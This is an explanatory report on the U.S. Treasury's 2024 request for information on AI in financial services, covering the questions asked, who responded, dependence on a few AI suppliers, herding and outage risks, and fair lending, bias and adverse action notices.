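# The U.S. Treasury's June 2024 Request for Information on AI in Financial Services

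## What did Treasury ask in June 2024, and who answered?

The U.S. Department of the Treasury issued its *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to seek public comment on how banks, insurers, lenders and other financial companies use artificial intelligence (AI). A request for information (RFI) does not propose a rule or bind anyone. Agencies use RFIs to gather facts and opinions before they decide whether to act, and Treasury wanted this one to "inform any potential policy deliberations or actions".

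Treasury released the request on 6 June 2024 and, as the news outlet PYMNTS reported, encouraged comments within 60 days. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 12 June (volume 89, page 50048), which is why some accounts give the later date. The comment period closed on 12 August, and Treasury received 103 letters. Jensen and Laxton (2024) summarised them in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, which Treasury published on 19 December.

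### Why Treasury asked

By then, financial firms had long used AI to underwrite loans and insurance, trade, answer customers and check their own compliance with the law. Most of these systems are what Treasury calls traditional AI, which learns from past data to predict or classify, as in machine-learning credit scores. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, was newer to the sector. Jensen and Laxton describe a major shift toward it in the two years before their report.

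Treasury had already written about AI in a November 2022 report on non-bank firms in consumer finance. It found that many of these firms' products used AI and thought the technology might widen access to credit. It also warned that models can learn to discriminate from historical data, and that firms' demand for data exposes consumers to new kinds of surveillance.

In Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, President Biden called for a whole-of-government approach to AI and directed Treasury to report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. Treasury issued that report in March 2024. Some firms had told Treasury that their existing risk management might not be adequate for newer kinds of AI. That concern extends well beyond cybersecurity, and in the RFI Treasury also asked about it in lending, insurance and investment.

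The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of U.S. regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary that monitors risks to the whole financial system, first named the use of AI in finance as a vulnerability in its 2023 annual report. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Treasury Department Issues Request for Information on the Use of AI* (2024), FSOC and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, opened a two-day conference on AI in the financial system the day Treasury released the RFI. The Federal Reserve, three other banking and credit union regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law, had issued a similar RFI in March 2021. They did so 20 months before the public release of ChatGPT, so the responses could be of little use to Treasury on generative AI.

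### Whom and what the RFI covered

Treasury took its definition of AI from Executive Order 14110, which had taken it from a federal statute. The order defines AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The system perceives its surroundings through inputs from machines and people, turns those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options for information or action.

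Treasury read the definition of AI broadly, counting statistical relationships and forecasts as outputs of AI, alongside generated content. The consultation can therefore cover the kind of scoring model lenders have used for years, as well as chatbots. Some respondents objected that the definition included ordinary statistics.

Treasury defined "financial institutions" just as broadly, as "any company that facilitates or provides financial products or services". A footnote lists banks, credit unions, insurers, fintech companies (technology firms that offer financial services), asset managers, broker-dealers and money transmitters, among others under federal or state regulators. These companies do not all follow the same rules. The federal banking agencies' model risk management guidance, which covers how to develop, validate and control models, applies to banking organisations but not to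 non-bank lenders that may run similar models. An answer about what "financial institutions" do can therefore be accurate for banks but not for their competitors.

Treasury also used the term "impacted entities" for everyone affected by firms' use of AI, including consumers, investors, regulators and the financial institutions themselves.

### The 19 questions

Respondents could answer all the questions or only those that concerned them, and Treasury asked them to cite data or give specific examples where they could. Several of the numbered questions contain multiple questions, including Question 7, which has five.

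Part A (questions 1 to 4) covers the use of AI. Treasury first asked whether its definition of AI should be broader or narrower. It then asked which models and tools firms use, and how they expect to use them in products and services, risk management, capital markets, internal operations, customer service, regulatory compliance and marketing. Question 3 covers how uses of AI differ within a single firm, and any concerns about reputation. Question 4 covers the barriers small institutions face if they want to use AI, and whether those barriers create risks.

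Part B contains 13 of the 19 questions, and only question 5 is mainly about benefits. In it, Treasury asked for evidence of benefits to firms, regulators and consumers, especially people with low and moderate incomes and communities that the financial system has served badly. It also asked whether AI had helped firms comply with fair lending law, which forbids discrimination in credit.

Questions 6 and 7 deal with explainability and bias. Explainability means being able to understand why a model produced a given output, or how it relates inputs to outputs. A bank that cannot do this will find it hard to judge whether the model is sound and may miss hidden bias. Treasury asked whether firms build their models in-house, buy them or adapt open-source code, and how far one firm's models connect to another's. It also asked about testing and governance, and whether firms have enough staff who understand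 the technology.

Question 8 is about data, including "alternative data", meaning information that credit bureaus do not usually keep on file. The usual examples are account balances, cash flow, and rent and utility payments, though lenders have also used data on an applicant's education.

Questions 9 and 10 covered consumer harm and fair lending. Treasury asked how firms guard against predatory targeting and dark patterns, which are interface designs that can manipulate a user's decision. It also asked how firms look for discrimination before they deploy a model, and raised the idea of changing the law to extend fair lending rules to services outside lending, such as bank accounts.

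The RFI's background text gives the legal context for these two questions. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating its specific reasons. In guidance from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB had told lenders that using a complex model does not excuse them from this requirement. Treasury also mentioned the search for a less discriminatory alternative as one of several testing methods still under development. Such an alternative is a model that meets the same business need with smaller disparities between protected groups.

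As part of question 11, on privacy, Treasury invited suggestions for how Congress or regulators might strengthen the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the 1999 law that governs what financial firms may do with customers' data. Firms often remove names from data before they sell it, and Treasury was concerned that better models might be able to work out whose data it was.

Question 12 is about fraud, such as criminals using AI to imitate a customer's face or voice. Question 13 is about using AI to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, and the risks of doing so.

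Question 14 deals only with insurance, which the states primarily regulate. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association, had adopted a model bulletin under which insurers should keep a written programme for the responsible use of AI. Treasury asked what insurers had changed in response. It also asked whether existing policies cover losses from AI and whether insurers had started to exclude them.

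Questions 15 to 17 cover operations and third-party risk, which is the risk a firm takes on when it depends on an outside supplier for a service. Treasury asked how firms vet and monitor AI suppliers, and what happens to confidential data the suppliers hold. Under 2023 guidance from the federal banking agencies, a bank remains responsible for compliance in activities it outsources, so buying a model does not transfer the bank's legal duties to the seller. Question 17 is about whether a firm can keep operating if its AI systems fail or someone tampers with them.

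Part C has two questions. In question 18, Treasury asked what it and others should do through legislation, regulation or supervision to promote innovation and competition and protect consumers. In question 19, it asked about the problems caused by differences in rules among U.S. jurisdictions and between the United States and other countries.

In questions 7 through 17, Treasury mostly asked what firms do or expect to do. Only the firms and their suppliers know that firsthand, so consumer advocates and academics, whom Treasury also invited to comment, had to argue without that knowledge.

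### The place of financial stability

Treasury devoted none of the 19 questions to financial stability, although its background text cites FSOC's warning and lists concentration, monoculture and herding among many potential risks. Concentration risk arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers or models, so that one failure affects them all. Monoculture is the sameness that results when firms rely on the same models or data. Herding is the tendency of investors or lenders to act alike at the same time, which similar models can encourage.

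Question 6, on the benefits and risks of interconnected models for firms and consumers, is the closest to the subject. Question 17 covers resilience, but only that of a firm's own operations. Treasury mentioned stability in passing in question 18, in a list of aims that also includes access to services and the fight against illicit finance.

Jensen and Laxton record that respondents raised systemic risk anyway. They explain in a footnote that financial stability and cybersecurity are not the focus of the report because Treasury had written or contributed to other work on both, but they include some remarks on systemic risk in a short chapter on concentration. The consultation is therefore a weaker guide to opinion on systemic risk than to opinion on lending or suppliers, and a letter may omit the subject only because the questions didn't cover it.

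### The respondents

According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Releases Report on the Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the letters came from financial firms, consumer advocacy groups, technology providers, fintech companies, trade associations and consulting firms, among others. The announcement doesn't name the respondents, and the report does not list them. Readers can identify them from the letters, which are in docket TREAS-DO-2024-0011 on the government's comment site. A number of respondents also posted their letters on their own websites.

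Trade associations wrote for most branches of the industry. The American Bankers Association (2024) signed jointly with 21 state bankers associations, and the Bank Policy Institute wrote for universal banks, regional banks and the major foreign banks in the United States. SIFMA's *Request for Comment on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the views of the securities industry and its asset management group, and the American Fintech Council's *Comment Letter to Treasury on RFI* (2024) presents those of fintech companies. The Investment Company Institute (2024) wrote for investment funds, the Crypto Council for Innovation (2024) for the digital-asset business, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) for business in general.

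The AI vendor Upstart (2024) sent a detailed letter. Upstart develops models that assess borrowers and supplies them to more than 100 banks and credit unions, so under the RFI's broad definition it is a financial institution as well as a vendor. OpenPolicy (2024) also calls itself a technology company, but its business is helping other companies take part in policymaking.

On the consumer side, the AFR Coalition (2024) sent a joint letter from 25 consumer, worker and racial justice organisations. Consumer Reports (2024) and the Consumer Federation of America (2024) wrote separately. Two think tanks, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact (2024), also sent a joint letter, and had published their own proposals for federal action on AI in June 2024. FinRegLab (2024), a nonprofit research centre that tests new technologies and data in finance, also responded, and is neither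 an industry group nor an advocacy group.

Some respondents were public authorities, a category missing from Treasury's list. The CFPB, one of the agencies that asked the questions in 2021, responded to Treasury's request. The Tennessee Attorney General (2024) wrote jointly with the attorneys general of 14 other states. The House Financial Services Committee (2024) sent a letter dated 14 August, two days after the deadline.

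### How far the record can be trusted

The respondents to Treasury's RFI chose themselves, so the letters over-represent organisations with a stake in the outcome and the staff to write about it. Counting letters is not much help either, because some came from a single company, while the American Bankers Association's letter came from 22 associations, the AFR Coalition's from 25 organisations and the Tennessee letter from 15 states.

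The letters are public, and Treasury told respondents to leave out confidential information, including anything confidential from bank examinations. A bank therefore could not report that examiners had found fault with one of its models. Firms often offered evidence they had produced themselves. Upstart, for instance, relied in part on internal studies to describe how well its models perform. Such evidence may be right, but it comes from tests designed by the company selling the product.

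In Treasury's summary, Jensen and Laxton use "respondent" both for those who sent letters and for those who gave their views directly to Treasury staff, so a statement about respondents may not be based on any of the 103 letters. They write that "some", "several" or "many" respondents held a view, and almost never give a number unless it is one or two. They don't always use these words consistently. In the chapter on recommendations, they write that "many" respondents support an opt-in rule, which would require a firm to get a consumer's consent before collecting data, but in the later chapter on consumers, they write that "some" support opt-in consent for data sharing.

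The report gives two percentages for the spread of generative AI, but both come from industry surveys that respondents had cited. The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2024) conducted one of these surveys with the accounting firm EY. The IIF was also a respondent and drew on the survey in its own comments.

Attribution is even rarer. Jensen and Laxton name the CFPB when they report its position on existing consumer law, but they usually don't say whether a view came from a bank, a vendor or a consumer group. As a result, FedScoop's *Treasury AI report seeks to mitigate risks in financial services sector* attributes the findings to "an industry fed up with patchwork regulations", although the respondents also included the industry's critics and one of its regulators.

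## What did respondents say about how firms use AI and their dependence on a few suppliers?

Financial firms use AI in virtually every part of their business, according to the responses that Jensen and Laxton summarised for Treasury. Most of the AI they use is traditional. In the summer of 2024 firms were still experimenting with generative AI, mainly in internal work where an employee could check the output. Few companies can build the large models behind generative AI, so banks that adopt it depend on suppliers they have little influence over.

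### What firms use AI for

Lenders use machine learning to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and at what price. Investment firms use it to find patterns in markets, place orders and offer automated advice. Property insurers check claims for inconsistencies and forecast losses from catastrophic weather, while life insurers use AI in pricing and underwriting. Compliance departments use it to verify customers' identities and flag transactions that may involve money laundering.

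Fraud detection is one of the oldest uses of AI in finance. A model learns how a customer normally pays and flags payments that don't fit, ideally before the money leaves the account. In the American Bankers Association (ABA) letter, *Response to Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks*, Miller (2024) writes that traditional AI has screened digital payments for decades.

Banks were trying generative AI on more routine office work. Programmers used it to write code, and banks were exploring its use by call-centre staff to search internal policies, by compliance staff to draft procedures and by others to collect data for regulatory reports. Miller told Treasury that banks had not deployed generative AI at scale and were very cautious about using it in lending. The hope that it would bring credit to people banks had previously refused was "still theoretical".

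Banks were also wary of letting large language models talk to customers, because a wrong answer can make a bank liable and damage its reputation. Many bank chatbots used traditional AI and gave fixed answers to keywords. According to Miller, banks vet their chatbots to keep them from negotiating rates or giving financial advice, but the American Fintech Council lists financial advice among the tasks that chatbots perform. Banks and fintech firms may therefore mean different things when they report using a chatbot.

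Respondents cited two surveys on the spread of generative AI. In the first, which IBM published in 2024, 78% of 600 bank executives worldwide said their institution was implementing generative AI for at least one use, but only 8% reported a systematic approach across the enterprise. The leading uses were risk and compliance (32%), client engagement (26%) and software development (24%). In the second, a 2023 survey by the IIF and EY, 86% of 65 financial firms expected generative AI to moderately or significantly increase the number of models they use.

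Neither of these figures shows how much of a firm's work depends on generative AI. A bank with only one small project counts towards IBM's 78%, and IBM sells AI to banks. The IIF-EY figure is a forecast by a small group of firms.

Both surveys are also old by the standards of this technology. The AI chapter of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* gives no newer adoption rate for U.S. financial firms. Its nearest measure is global corporate investment in AI across all industries, which reached $252 billion in 2024. The chapter also describes a newer kind of system, agentic AI, which pursues goals with some autonomy. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2025 that firms were adopting AI at a striking pace, according to *Fed Governor Says Central Banks Must Keep Pace*.

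Criminals also use generative AI. Respondents described forged identity documents, convincing phishing messages and attempts to trick call-centre staff into granting access to customers' accounts. Miller also describes cloned voices and simulated video calls, and considers smaller institutions especially vulnerable. Some respondents recommended passkeys, which let customers log in with a key stored on their device and unlocked by a face or fingerprint. The ABA was working on ways for banks to check identity documents against government records.

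### How the dependence arises

Only a few companies develop the most capable generative models, because doing so typically takes vast amounts of training data, advanced computing power and a great deal of money. Other companies build products on these foundation models. Respondents told Treasury that numerous financial applications could depend on only a handful of them.

According to Miller, many community banks buy finished AI products because they lack the staff or data to build their own. Regional and large banks often adapt a supplier's model or ask the supplier to adapt it, and large banks also build some models themselves. Even the largest banks have trouble getting custom products from the few companies that develop foundation models.

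A bank may not know that it depends on a particular model. Its supplier may use a subcontractor that uses AI, possibly without telling the supplier. Contracts often run for several years, and a supplier can add AI to a product after the bank has signed. The bank then has to test and monitor a system that it didn't budget for.

Many respondents expected vendor lock-in to become a problem with AI. Once a bank has built a product into its operations, switching to another can be expensive and difficult. The bank stays legally responsible, so it can end up answering to regulators for a model it did not build and cannot easily replace.

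### What suppliers withhold and examiners ask

Bank regulators expect banks to validate their models, which means testing whether a model is sound and suitable for its purpose. To validate a purchased model, a bank needs to know how the supplier developed and tested it. Miller reports that suppliers rarely help with validation and may share the necessary details only reluctantly. Banks ask for transparency clauses in their contracts, but suppliers often refuse in order to protect proprietary information.

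Community banks often lack the market power to negotiate what they want from suppliers, and large banks also struggle to negotiate with the biggest technology companies. Some large banks have persuaded suppliers to customise products, but a small bank may be unable to switch off an AI feature it doesn't want, or the product may not work as advertised without it. Many community banks had not yet checked whether their suppliers used AI.

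Some banks had begun sending suppliers questionnaires about AI. These help only if the supplier answers fully, and a bank may still learn of a change only after it has happened. A bank can also ask a supplier to cover losses, but Miller points out that this protection depends on the supplier's ability to honor its promise.

Community bankers told the ABA that some examiners had added to the difficulty by expecting bank staff to explain the software code behind AI models. Miller argues that examiners should focus on what goes into a model, what comes out and what happens as a result. The argument is particularly strong for large language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings learned in training. A bank employee could understand every line of the code and still be unable to explain a particular answer. Some examiners also wanted a detailed account of how suppliers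 used AI, while others asked only how the bank was approaching AI.

The ABA's account is useful because few other respondents could describe bank examinations, but it gives only one side of a commercial dispute. Miller names no suppliers and does not say how many banks had these experiences. The complaint also supports the ABA's request that regulators impose obligations directly on suppliers. Other respondents warned that excessive disclosure could expose trade secrets and personal data or help attackers.

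SIFMA, which represents the securities industry, was more confident, arguing that firms can manage AI suppliers through their existing processes, using "commercially reasonable diligence, audits, and contractual terms". That may be realistic for a large asset manager that suppliers want as a customer, but it does not address the problem of a community bank whose supplier refuses an audit.

### Remedies and objections

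Many respondents wanted suppliers to disclose more. Several favoured a short standard form modelled on food nutrition labels, an idea Treasury had promised to explore in its March 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity. Such a label might list a model's intended uses, the tests it has passed and its known weaknesses, so that a small bank could compare products without negotiating for the information. Others wanted suppliers to disclose every use of AI, which would help banks trace risks further down the supply chain. Standard forms would make suppliers easier to check, but they would not settle how much proprietary information a supplier must reveal. A bank with only one realistic supplier would also gain little from being able to compare products.

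Certification would go further by having an outside body assess a product, so that each bank could rely on the result instead of repeating the work. OpenPolicy also favoured independent evaluations of generative models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had asked about a voluntary certification scheme in 2020 but dropped the work after a change of leadership. Miller wanted the agencies to take it up again.

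One respondent feared that a licensing requirement would worsen concentration. A large developer can spread the cost of approval over many customers, while a new competitor may be unable to afford it. SIFMA similarly said that requiring expensive compliance procedures for every AI application could leave the technology in the hands of large firms. The ABA proposed voluntary certification instead. But it also wanted regulators to give weight to a certificate when they judge a bank's compliance, so banks might avoid uncertified products anyway.

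Some respondents preferred to have the government examine suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal banking agencies can regulate and examine certain companies that provide services to banks. An agency could use this power to obtain information that a community bank cannot get through a contract. The power does not cover every supplier. Some regulators of other financial firms lack an equivalent power, and Treasury wanted Congress to close that gap. Miller wanted regulators to consult the industry extensively before acting on concentration, because the solutions are not simple.

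Two respondents proposed measures against lock-in. One proposal would require AI providers to make it easy for customers to move to a competing system. The other was a framework for managing supply-chain risk, with checks on suppliers similar to those banks make on their own customers. Easier switching would improve a bank's bargaining position, but it would do less for resilience if the old and new products both ran on the same foundation model.

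Open-source models are another option, since a bank can inspect the code and run the model on computers it controls. Respondents who supported them hoped to reduce dependence on a few companies. Others pointed out that the developer may have tested the code for a different purpose than the bank's, so those tests may not show that it is safe for the bank to use. The bank would have to validate the model itself, and the American Fintech Council notes that smaller institutions often lack the necessary expertise and still run old systems that cannot support advanced AI.

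### Two routes to financial instability

Dependence on a supplier is a problem for an individual bank, while concentration risk affects the whole financial system. Jensen and Laxton largely leave stability and cybersecurity to other publications, including a November 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the global financial system. But they record two ways respondents thought the use of AI could cause wider problems.

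One risk is an outage. Suppose 30 banks screen payments for fraud using six competing products, all of which run on one developer's model. Five banks use each product. Each bank screens $200 million of payments a day and holds any payment it cannot screen. If the developer's service fails for a day, the banks hold $6 billion, and the people and companies waiting for that money may miss payments of their own. The banks can't switch to a competing product, because all six have stopped. If each product ran on a different developer's model, one failure would affect five banks and $1 billion of payments.

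Miller warns that a large outage or cyberattack could be disastrous if banks come to rely on AI for critical services. Each bank in the example might have had a sensible plan for the failure of its own product, but the banks are still vulnerable because their plans are connected in a way that no single bank can see.

The other route is similar behaviour, which does not require anything to break down. Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same company's bonds and use the same model to interpret financial news. The model wrongly interprets an announcement as a sign of trouble at the company, and every fund sells a fifth of its holding. Together they put $2 billion of bonds up for sale in a market where buyers normally take $500 million a day. The price falls sharply, the model treats the fall as further bad news, and the funds sell again. If the funds had used different models, three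 might each have sold $200 million and one might have bought $200 million, for net sales of $400 million.

Deposits could leave a bank in much the same way if many companies used similar software to decide where to keep their cash. Respondents mentioned that AI could drive bank runs, and some thought connections between opaque models would make herding harder to predict. Miller describes a slower version of the problem, in which similar AI outputs lead many institutions to miss the same information or accept the same false assumption.

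The strength of this second argument depends on how firms use the models. Two funds with the same model may still act differently if they give it different data, set different risk limits or let managers override it, and funds with different models may sell together because the models were trained on the same historical data. The number of suppliers is therefore a better guide to the risk of an outage than to the risk of herding.

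Some respondents wanted regulators to require staged rollouts or circuit breakers. In a staged rollout, a firm introduces a system to a small part of its business and watches the results before extending it. This can reveal faults within one firm, but not what happens when ten funds use the same system. A circuit breaker limits or stops a system that behaves harmfully, for example by pausing automated sales once they pass a set amount. In the bond example, that could interrupt the second round of selling. It would not restore service if a supplier failed, so banks also need a backup that runs on a different model.

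### What official bodies found in 2025 and 2026

The danger from shared suppliers has received more official attention than herding. In the AI chapter of its December 2025 report, the Financial Stability Oversight Council warned that smaller firms do not fully control the AI they obtain from others. The council set up a working group on AI and began a separate effort to prepare for cyberattacks or disruptions at critical service providers. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) notes that the report emphasizes third-party providers in its discussion of cybersecurity. Treasury's Office of Financial Research, in its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), likewise identified these providers as a weak point because problems can spread through them from one customer to another.

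Concern became more urgent in 2026 as AI models got better at finding weaknesses in software. In June, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would impair their ability to send money. At the end of August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), he asked firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once or in technology they share.

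That is close to the outage respondents had described two years earlier, although Bailey worried mainly about an attack, while respondents had also worried about ordinary failures. The FSB has since published 12 practices for financial institutions to consider when they adopt AI, as Hodge (2026) reported in November in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*.

The European Central Bank published research on shared suppliers the same month. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* reports that the researchers found institutions using the same technology could face common risks, even when they used it for different tasks. A bank that uses it to check credit applications could therefore have the same weakness as an asset manager that uses it to choose investments, even if the two don't compete in the same market.

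FSOC has said less about herding, and its 2025 chapter on AI does not discuss it. In February 2025 Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, which might make markets more volatile, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). Canadian securities regulators also concluded in a 2025 report that heavy reliance on a few models could affect volatility and make it harder to trade, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*.

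A more widely quoted figure comes from the Federal Reserve's autumn 2025 survey, in which 30% of market contacts named AI as a possible shock to the financial system within 12 to 18 months. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) puts the number of people surveyed at 23, so 30% is about seven people. According to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), their main concern was that investors' enthusiasm for AI had pushed up share prices and that a change of mood could cause large losses. This concern has little to do with either route, because such losses could occur even if no bank used AI.

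## What did respondents say about bias, explanations and consumer protection?

Banks, consumer groups and the CFPB agreed in their letters that lenders using AI must obey the same fair lending laws as other lenders. They disagreed about whether lenders were complying, how to check, and what lenders owe applicants who are rejected by their models.

The main federal laws against lending discrimination are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Housing Act. ECOA forbids discrimination in any part of a credit transaction based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex, marital status and age. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans and also forbids discrimination based on disability and family status. A lender can break either law even if its model uses no data on race or sex.

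### How a model discriminates without using race or sex

A lending model learns from records of past loans, which reflect how lenders treated people at the time. If lenders overcharged Black borrowers, more of those borrowers will have fallen behind on payments, and the model may learn to rate similar applicants as poor risks. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact (2024) warn that training data may reflect redlining, the practice of refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods because of who lived there.

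Other variables can also stand in for race. *Comments of National Consumer Law Center* (Williamson, 2024), written on behalf of the center's low-income clients, cites Federal Reserve figures showing that the typical white family had $285,000 in wealth in 2022 and the typical Black family $44,900. Savings help to predict repayment, but because of this gap, a model that favours applicants with savings will also tend to favour white applicants. Williamson argues that, with enough data, almost any input can be correlated with a protected characteristic.

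The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, whether or not the lender is prejudiced. A model that includes race, or a proxy for it, can fall into this category. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. A court or regulator first asks whether the policy has that effect, then whether it serves a legitimate business interest. If it does, they then ask whether a reasonable alternative would serve the same interest with less harm.

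Federal policy on disparate impact has changed since the consultation. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order cannot undo the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that recognised such liability under the Fair Housing Act. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to amend Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, to state that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The letters describe the law as of August 2024, so anyone relying on them will need to check the current text of Regulation B.

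### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to a lender for loans. The lender's current model approves 60% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants. Dividing 45 by 60 gives a ratio of 0.75. The lender builds other versions of the model by removing variables, changing their weights or retraining it with a penalty for disparities. One version still approves 60% of the white applicants but approves 51% of the Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.85 and gives 60 more Black applicants a loan.

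The new version is almost as accurate. Given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the current model gives the repaying borrower the better score 80% of the time, and the new version does so 79% of the time. If the new version can meet the lender's business needs, it is a less discriminatory alternative. In its letter, the CFPB told Treasury that robust testing should include searching for such models and using them.

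The example also shows why firms asked which metric and threshold apply. A rule of thumb from employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the current model would fail and the alternative would pass. ECOA sets no such threshold for credit. A regulator could instead use the gap in approval rates, which falls from 15 percentage points to 9, or compare only the applicants who would have repaid. None of these measures would detect the higher interest rates the lender charges the Black borrowers it approves.

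It is also unclear how much accuracy a lender must give up. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) describes how the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored fair lending at the AI vendor Upstart, and how the monitorship ended in disagreement over less discriminatory alternatives. Upstart insisted that any loss of accuracy would hurt its competitive position. By that standard, it could reject the alternative in the example for being one percentage point less accurate.

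Lenders may not know their own approval ratios. Mortgage lenders collect data on race, but the rules described in the Consumer Federation of America's letter prevented most other lenders from asking applicants about it. Those lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses. When the CFPB tested this method on mortgage applicants in 2014, the method overestimated the share of minority applicants and undercounted white ones. A lender using it might mistake an error in the estimates for an improvement in its model. The federation wanted clear rules for collecting data on race, and limits to stop lenders from using it for marketing.

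The two sides were closer on the need for guidance than on other issues. The American Fintech Council endorsed two consumer groups' joint call for clarity about the expectation that lenders search for less discriminatory models. Clear rules would reassure cautious lenders and make it harder for others to claim they did not know what to test.

### Does AI widen access to credit?

The American Fintech Council argued that traditional credit scores use limited data and exclude many people who could repay. Machine learning can draw on more information and, in the council's view, lead to more approvals and fewer defaults. In the ABA's letter, Miller (2024) gave the example of a person with no credit score who may have paid rent on time for years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said more broadly that financial firms had used AI for decades and that consumers had benefited.

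Williamson accepts that new data may help some borrowers but says it can harm others. Reports of late rent could put a struggling tenant at risk of homelessness. Reports of unpaid utility bills may discourage people from using state protections against power shutoffs. Williamson considers bank account data more promising, but it can reveal where people shop and get medical care.

Williamson cites a 2020 study by Andreas Fuster and three co-authors that compared a machine-learning model with older methods of predicting mortgage default. The new model was more accurate and would have accepted more applicants overall, but it produced higher and more varied interest rates for some minority groups. The share of borrowers who gained from the model was about 10 percentage points higher among white and Asian borrowers than among Black and Hispanic ones.

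Both sides can cite Upstart's record. The company said its model accepted more borrowers of colour than traditional models did. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the model charged higher rates to hypothetical applicants who had attended community colleges, historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart later changed how it used education data. The test showed that a person's college could affect the price of a loan, but because the applicants were hypothetical, it could not show how many real borrowers paid more.

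In the RFI, Treasury cited another study as evidence that carefully designed AI can reduce bias. A footnote adds that fintech lenders still charged Black and Latino borrowers 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more than otherwise equivalent borrowers. That gap would cost about $237 in the first year of a $300,000 mortgage.

The footnote gives the wrong population for that figure. The study's 2019 working paper reports a gap of 7.9 basis points on home-purchase mortgages for lenders in general, and 3.6 basis points on refinancing. The researchers also found that fintech lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. An earlier draft by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2018) found a gap of about 8 basis points at both kinds of lender.

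The published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), gives less support to the idea that fintech reduces bias. It covers mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These government-sponsored companies take on the risk of default, so a lender cannot easily justify a higher rate as compensation for that risk. On these loans, fintech lenders' racial gaps were similar to those of other lenders. Their gaps were smaller than other lenders' on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration from 2009 to 2015, and on refinancing loans it insured in 2018 and 2019. The study compares types of lender, so it cannot isolate the effect of machine learning.

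### Explaining a refusal

The adverse action notice that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires has two purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and to have a chance to correct mistakes.

A simple scorecard makes the notice easy to write. Suppose an applicant needs 620 points and gets 590, having lost 25 for a short credit history and 15 for high card balances. The lender can give those as the reasons. A machine-learning model may use more than 1,500 variables, as Upstart once said its model did, and the effect of one variable can depend on another. A recent change of job might count against an applicant only if she also has little in savings. The lender must decide whether the reason was the job, the savings or the combination, and two reasonable methods of dividing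 the score among the variables may give different answers.

The Consumer Federation of America argued that the standard notice forms do not suit such models, because the forms offer a short list of reasons and date from a time when the most advanced lending models were linear. It wanted the CFPB to redesign them. It also denied that lenders must choose between accuracy and explanation, citing research on simpler models that people can interpret. Miller, by contrast, wrote that the basis for some AI outputs may be difficult or impossible to determine. Williamson argued that lenders should rebuild or discard models they cannot explain.

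The ABA complained mainly about how specific a reason must be. In a 2023 guidance circular, the CFPB said that "purchasing history" was not enough if the real reason was more specific, such as what the applicant bought and where. Miller thought this might be inconsistent with the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, which lets a lender cite a factor such as "age of collateral" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. In 2020, the CFPB suggested that this flexibility could help lenders that use AI, but it later called that statement incomplete.

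Williamson cites the same official interpretation to support the circular. The two documents are compatible because a lender can name a factor precisely, such as "age of collateral" rather than the vague "purchasing history," without explaining why it is important in the model. But Miller had reason to ask for clarification, since neither document specifies how much detail is enough when hundreds of small factors contribute to a refusal.

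The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the status of its 2022 and 2023 circulars on adverse action notices before relying on them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### Whether existing safeguards are enough

In its letter, which it now marks as archived and possibly outdated, the CFPB allowed no exemption for AI and said that a firm that cannot use a technology lawfully "should not use the technology". It also argued that equal enforcement encourages innovation because firms have less reason to invest in avoiding the law. The CFPB had previously experimented with special treatment for individual firms, including no-action letters, which offer some assurance against enforcement. It said that these programmes had sometimes waived important protections and that some firms had advertised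 the approvals as official endorsements.

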